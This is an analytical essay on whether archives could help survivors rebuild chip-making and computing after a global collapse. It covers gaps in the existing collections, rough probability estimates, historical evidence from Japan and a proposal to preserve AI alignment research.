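In the table, "good" means that a suitably equipped reader could work from the collection, and "some" means that it explains the subject but leaves out important steps. A dash means that it holds little or nothing on the subject. The ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has tried to rebuild anything from these collections alone.

| Collection | Materials | Chip process | Computer design | Software | Networks | Decoding |
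|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Code Vault and Tech Tree | Some | Some | Some | Good | Good | Good |
| Manual for Civilization | Some | – | – | – | – | Not needed |
| Rosetta Disk | – | – | – | – | – | Languages only |
| Memory of Mankind | – | – | – | – | – | Languages only |
| Lunar libraries | Some | Some | Some | – | Some | Good |
| Survivor Library | Good | – | – | – | Some | – |
| Barbarastollen | – | – | – | – | – | Not needed |
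| Internet Archive | Good | Some | Good | Good | Good | – |
| Software Heritage | – | – | – | Good | Some | – |
| Patents and university libraries | Good | Some | Good | Some | Good | Not needed |

The collections designed to last longest are mostly the least useful for rebuilding computing and networking. The Rosetta Disk and the ceramic tablets might outlast every computer, while the Internet Archive, which has good material on almost everything, would start to disappear within a few years. University libraries are the main exception, since their holdings are both durable and relevant. No collection rates better than "some" for its coverage of the chip-making process.

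### Missing process recipes

Patents expire, but a company can protect a manufacturing process as a trade secret for as long as it keeps the process secret. The public record therefore lacks a great deal of information about how current chips are made, though survivors couldn't use those processes anyway.

The gap is narrower for a chip of about 1970. Grove's book, the University of Notre Dame's student manual and Zeloof's notes would together let a reader who can buy the materials make simple transistors. They don't include a factory's full record of settings, tests and failures from thousands of wafers, and no complete production recipe for the Intel 4004 seems to be public.

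Intel or another old manufacturer could probably supply the process records, if they have survived. A process more than fifty years old has hardly any commercial value, and Intel has already published the drawings for the chip. Retired engineers could add what the documents leave out. A company's lawyers might hesitate over old contracts with suppliers, but asking would take little effort.

### Missing chemistry

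Chemical suppliers' trade secrets are a more serious problem. A chip-making manual typically specifies a named brand of resist, or acid of "electronic grade". The supplier's purity figures describe what is in the bottle but not how to make it, so the instruction is useless if the supplier no longer exists.

Patents and older books again fill part of the gap. The literature on resists includes the basic compositions, and general chemistry books explain how to distil acids. But Grove's readers could buy silicon wafers, and Lunge wrote before anyone needed acid pure enough for a transistor. Instructions are missing for the steps in between, which are taking acid from a lead chamber, purifying a litre of it in a suitable vessel, and showing with simple equipment that it is clean enough. They are also missing for making a few kilograms of trichlorosilane, the liquid that chemists distil to purify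 silicon. Each part probably exists somewhere in the published literature, but no catalogue seems to offer a tested account of the whole route at that scale. Chemists would have to produce one in a laboratory.

### Standards behind a paywall

Some networking standards are restricted, but many are free. The internet's specifications, the RFCs, are free, and the International Telecommunication Union publishes most of its standards for modems and telephone networks without charge. The IEEE, the engineers' society behind Ethernet, makes its network standards free to download about six months after publication. An archivist could spend an afternoon downloading standards and have nearly all those needed for a basic network.

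An archive would still need permission to print and give away copies of documents that are free to download. The chip-making industry body SEMI charges for most of its standards on wafers, chemicals and equipment. A small factory making chips like those of 1970 could manage without these standards. It would choose one wafer size and one set of fittings, and write them down so that the next town could make compatible parts.

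### Copyright and the missing middle decades

Copyright explains why free collections cover steam engines well and transistors poorly. In the United States, the copyright on books published before 1931 has expired. The transistor dates from 1947, and the first integrated circuits from around 1960. Some American books published between 1931 and about 1960 are also free to copy because their publishers did not renew the copyright, but someone has to check each title. Grove's 1967 book will probably not be free to copy until 2063.

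The Internet Archive removed about 500,000 titles from lending after a group of publishers sued it for copyright infringement over its lending of scanned books, and an American appeals court ruled against it in 2024. American law lets libraries make up to three replacement copies of a published book that is damaged, lost or deteriorating, if they can't buy another at a fair price. This helps a library maintain its own collection, but it doesn't allow anyone to print fifty sets for a recovery programme.

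Publishers might agree to license old technical books that no longer sell, particularly for sealed copies. Negotiating with hundreds of them would be slow, and many authors and companies are hard to trace. But copyright protects words and drawings, not facts, so a writer can take the growth rate of oxide at 1,000 °C from Grove's book, test it, and publish it in new words and drawings. Somebody would have to write most of the text anyway, because survivors need simpler explanations than the existing books offer.

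## How much records would speed recovery, and whether that is desirable

No existing collection contains a recovery library, so somebody would have to write, test and print most of it. Whether that would be worth the money depends on how likely the library is to make a difference, and how large and desirable that difference would be.

### The chance that an archive matters

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) studied a similar question about shelters that hold supplies and people trained to rebuild. Such a shelter makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. An archive of chip-making has to meet four conditions. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and the first covers the next hundred years.

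| Condition, given the ones above it | Invented chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A collapse ends chip-making worldwide | 5% | 5% |
| Survivors can recover far enough to use the records | 50% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary libraries can't supply the same knowledge | 30% | 0.75% |
| People find the archive and use it | 20% | 0.15% |

The archive will matter only if four conditions all hold. Each has at least a 5% chance, but the chance of all four holding is about 1 in 670. If each of the four probabilities were half as large, that chance would be about 1 in 10,700.

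The records could still be good value. Suppose they cost $10 million and would bring computing to ten million people fifty years sooner, a gain of 500 million person-years. With a 0.15% chance of success, the expected gain is 750,000 person-years, at about $13 each. With the halved figures, each costs $213. Real estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, so the calculation is more useful for finding the weakest condition than for setting a budget.

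For the first condition, Denkenberger and colleagues put the average chance of a near-total loss of industry worldwide at 0.3% a year in one version of their model and 0.09% in another, or about 26% and 9% over a century. Both estimates are largely guesswork, and the chance of losing chip-making for good must be lower, because engineers might get the power back within a few years. On the second condition, GiveWell, which advises donors, published one grant-maker's guess in 2015 that full recovery is much more likely than not, though the chance of failure is "highly uncertain".

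Ordinary libraries would probably preserve a great deal. After the first atomic bomb test, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying ten copies around the country. The librarian's rough plan covered 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the idea, partly because they feared causing a panic and partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery from collapse, makes a similar argument. She counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear alliances.

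But the third condition depends heavily on the subject. Thousands of libraries have a book on germ theory, but none seems to have a tested recipe for purifying silicon by the kilogram. If libraries had a 1% chance of failing to supply the book and a 90% chance of failing to supply the recipe, multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions would give 0.005% for the book and 0.45% for the recipe. A donor would therefore do far more good by paying for the missing recipe than by burying another copy of a famous textbook.

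The conditions also depend on one another. Beckstead points out that many catastrophes do too little damage for a refuge to be needed, or too much for it to help. An archive, similarly, would be most useful between the extremes. To illustrate with more invented figures, after a mild collapse survivors might have a 90% chance of recovering, and libraries only a 5% chance of failing them, so the chance of both is 4.5%. For a severe collapse, 60% and 40% give 24%, and for a near-extinction, 10% and 90% give 9%.

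Beckstead ended up doubtful about refuges, because submarines, existing bunkers and more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples already provide some of the same protection. This objection is weaker against an archive, which doesn't have to keep anyone alive and costs far less than a staffed bunker.

### Rodriguez on lasting stagnation

Rodriguez asked whether a collapse could permanently prevent humanity from recovering. She wrote her analysis in 2019 and 2020 and published it unfinished more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. Lewis Dartnell supervised the work, so it isn't independent of his views.

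She considers a pessimistic case, in which the survivors' descendants have lost both industry and farming. Farming arose separately in several regions once the climate settled after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly if the climate allows. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain, and spread before anyone else could invent it. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

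Rodriguez treats the wait for industry as random, with the same chance of ending in any year. If Britain industrialised about when one should have expected, the average wait is around 10,000 years. If Britain was so lucky that only one history in ten would have got there as soon, it is around 90,000. She then estimates how much faster things would go with what the old civilisation left behind:

| What is different the second time | Effect on speed |
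|---|---|
| Depleted resources, but leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge, mostly in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the waits by these totals gives 100 to 3,700 years in her main case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one.

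Books make a surprisingly modest difference on these numbers. Without the second row, the main range would be about 220 to 4,000 years, so books save about 110 to 370 years. The table probably understates how much they help, because Rodriguez's example of a helpful value is the scientific method, and a book can teach at least part of that. She also calls her figures for institutions very speculative. But her estimate for books already counts existing libraries, so a new archive would add only what they lack.

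She then compares the wait with the risk that a natural disaster wipes people out first. If recovery takes T years on average and the yearly risk of extinction is r, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + rT)

The genus *Homo* has survived long enough to suggest a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, which would give humanity a 97 to 99.99% chance of recovering. The shorter history of our own species is barely consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 14,000 a year, which would lower the bottom of that range to 32%.

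At the lower risk, recovering a thousand years sooner reduces the chance of extinction by only about 0.1 percentage points. The main argument for speed is therefore that it would spare people from living without modern medicine, plentiful food or electric light. Rodriguez has since become somewhat more worried about stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for millennia, a problem that records about computers would do little to prevent.

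### Is knowledge what survivors would lack?

Dartnell thinks the hardest physical problem would be getting enough heat for smelting and cement. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he warned planners not to assume that something is easy to make because a supermarket sells it for 99p, since that price depends on an industrial system shoppers don't see. There may also be problems that no manual could solve. Dartnell drafted a ten-step guide to setting up a democracy but threw it away, partly because whoever had the biggest gun would make those decisions.

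Alexander Rose, who directed the Long Now Foundation for many years, doubts that knowledge is the main problem, because technology such as the Roman aqueducts also needs a society to maintain it. Rose adds that well over a billion people live largely outside the formal economy, and that survivors would learn more from them than from "a manual on restarting the internet". Rose also suspects that these projects attract people who wrongly imagine that a collapse would be a fun challenge.

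Roman concrete seems to support Rose. Rodriguez notes that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing, and argues that modern survivors would do better because they would have books. But the Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to mix lime with volcanic ash, and copies of his book survived, so medieval builders evidently needed more than a written description.

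Japan is the best evidence on the other side. For *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues in 33 languages for technical books. In 1870, 84% of them were in English, French, German or Italian, and someone who read only Arabic could have found just 71. Japanese readers were hardly better off. Translators had no words for much of the new machinery, so the government produced technical dictionaries and paid for translations on a huge scale. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

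Japan's exports changed at about the same time. In 1883, fifteen years after the country's political revolution, 80% were still raw or barely processed goods. The share of manufactured goods then tripled in thirteen years. Juhász and colleagues tested whether the books mattered. They estimated how much each industry could gain from the new technology by measuring how closely the wording of its manuals matched that of British patents. In Japan, industries with a closer match grew faster, but only after the translations. Countries without technical books in their own languages showed no such pattern on average.

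The timing and the comparison between countries make this fairly convincing evidence that written instructions can matter a great deal. Juhász and colleagues call access to them perhaps necessary, "although not sufficient". Japan could also import machines and hire foreign engineers, which survivors could not do. It had a working government too, so its experience doesn't refute Rose's point about society, but it does strengthen the case for translating a recovery library, with a technical glossary, before a collapse.

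A related objection is that electronics would come far too late to matter. One commenter on *Civilization Recovery Kits*, a proposal for a world with 10,000 to 100,000 people left, argues that only health, farming and education would matter for generations. Another expects knowledge of post-1950 technology to be mostly useless for just as long, except as a guide to scavenged machines. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, thinks that in a refuge of a hundred people, "books would impart knowledge that had little practical application".

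For so few people, that is almost certainly right. But in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Rodriguez also considers much milder disasters. A pandemic that killed half the world's population would leave about four billion people and all their equipment. A nuclear war and the famine that followed might kill 90%, leaving some 800 million. Either population could be large enough to make chips, and both would need radios, pumps and controllers from the start. In her worst case, 99.99% die and 800,000 people remain. Growing at 1 to 2% a year, they would take between 180 and 360 years to reach 30 million, about the size at which chip-making starts to look feasible, and good paper can last that long.

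Health, farming and schoolbooks should still come first in the library. Chip-makers need food and good health, and they can't use the equation for oxide growth without algebra. Since electronics depends on these subjects, including them doesn't mean leaving out chip-making.

### Recovery tools, or keeping industry running

For a few months in 2022, there seemed to be plenty of money for this work. The Future Fund, which Beckstead helped launch that February, planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. Its list of projects included ensuring "reliable access to the tools, resources, skills and knowledge" for rebuilding industry after a nuclear war or the worst kind of pandemic, and drills to test them. The Future Fund (2022) also offered $5,000 for each new idea it added to the list, in the competition that attracted the restart-manual proposal. The fund's backer, the cryptocurrency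 exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned.

Dartnell liked the idea of drills but saw a limit to what they could show. A drill might involve a few dozen people for a few months, while a real society has thousands of people and would take years or generations to recover. A drill can test whether a team can make an acid from the instructions, but not whether a town would keep making it for thirty years.

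Denkenberger and colleagues deal with an earlier stage, how to feed people and keep them cooperating after a solar storm, a cyberattack or high-altitude nuclear explosions have stopped electricity and industry. They propose funding backup radios, government plans, and tested instructions for tasks such as treating water, making hand tools and adapting cars for animals to pull. They estimate this would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million, compared with about $100 billion to protect the world's grids against solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses.

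They estimate the benefit with another chain of multiplication. One version of the model mostly uses Denkenberger's judgements and a poll of people at a 2018 conference, and the other uses those of a co-author, Anders Sandberg. These are the average inputs for a near-total loss of industry:

| | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a given year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
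| Share of that loss the programme would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Product | 0.019% | 0.00019% |

The two products differ a hundredfold, mostly because they use different estimates of how well the programme would work. Denkenberger and colleagues compare the programme with research on making advanced AI safe. In both versions, they put about 99% confidence on the first money spent on the programme doing more good. For the last dollar, confidence falls to 88% in one version and about 50% in the other. Denkenberger founded the organisation that promotes these measures, and AI has advanced so much since 2018 that the comparison is out of date. The case for the first few million dollars still looks strong, because almost nobody had spent anything on this.

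None of these results applies to archives. Denkenberger and colleagues mention the permanent loss of technical information as one reason why civilisation might not recover, but they don't estimate how likely it is or how far a stored library would reduce the risk, so a supporter of archives would have to supply both numbers. The two projects could still work well together. If the radios and plans succeeded, fewer people would need the archive, and if they only partly succeeded, more people would be left to use it and the radios could tell them where it was.

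### Would a faster recovery be good?

A restart manual could make its finders very powerful. In the discussion under *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, one commenter imagines a group that industrialises within decades while everyone else still uses stone tools. The commenter suggests locking each stage of the manual behind a test of the readers' values. The tests would probably fail, because people could break the locks or give the answers they thought were wanted. They would also keep medical knowledge from people who didn't pass. Putting many open copies in many countries would protect people better, although regions with dams, ores and machine shops would still get ahead.

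The records would be dangerous long before anyone made a chip, because the nitric acid used to etch silicon is also used to make explosives. Dartnell considered leaving gunpowder out of *The Knowledge*, but kept it in because people need it for mines, quarries and canals. He thinks a rebuilding society should decide for itself which technologies to accept. That is reasonable for gunpowder, which has many peaceful uses, but there is no similar reason to include designs for nuclear or biological weapons.

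Another commenter worries that technology is the most likely cause of a collapse, so a representative sample of today's knowledge might lead the next civilisation to the same disaster. The commenter suggests choosing carefully what to record, for example by describing thorium reactors but not uranium ones. This would work much less well for computing, because the same processor can run a clinic's equipment or guide a missile. Leaving out chips altogether would probably only delay their return. Rodriguez argues that to stop technology from coming back, every group of survivors would have to reject it and keep rejecting it for centuries.

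Some people think the quality of the rebuilt society matters more than how soon it arrives. A commenter on *Civilization Recovery Kits* guesses that this holds even for someone who wants as many good future lives as possible. A civilisation's self-destruction is also some evidence that it handles dangerous situations badly, which is a reason to expect less of its successor. But the commenter thinks that people who rebuild from a higher starting point might keep more of the old institutions and learn more from past mistakes. The commenter also admits that a slower recovery could plausibly be better.

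Nobody knows how to write a book that would make a distant society wiser. An honest history of what went wrong would still be worth including, and a hundred pages would take up a thousandth of the library.

*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a 2022 proposal, addresses the danger of AI systems that don't do what people intend. It proposes collecting all the research on preventing this, known as AI alignment, storing it on several media such as paper and CDs, and sending "alignment backup kits" to people around the world, with small grants for keeping them safe. The plan also includes refuges where researchers could continue their work, supported by farming or fishing. The proposer hopes that a collapse would delay more capable AI by decades or centuries while the theory kept advancing.

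One commenter thought that saving the researchers might matter as much as saving their papers, because others may not be able to learn their intuitions from text. Another warned that the public would see the refuges as an ark for a privileged few. A commenter also suggested that a catastrophe might be one of the few remaining ways to survive advanced AI, and someone asked whether people who believed that might try to cause one.

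Printing the research would be cheap, and general arguments and records of past failures could still be useful centuries later. Studies of particular AI models would mean much less to readers without such models. A society making its first simple chips would also be decades from needing any of the research. But the plan relies on a long delay before advanced AI returns, and good chip-making records would shorten that delay.
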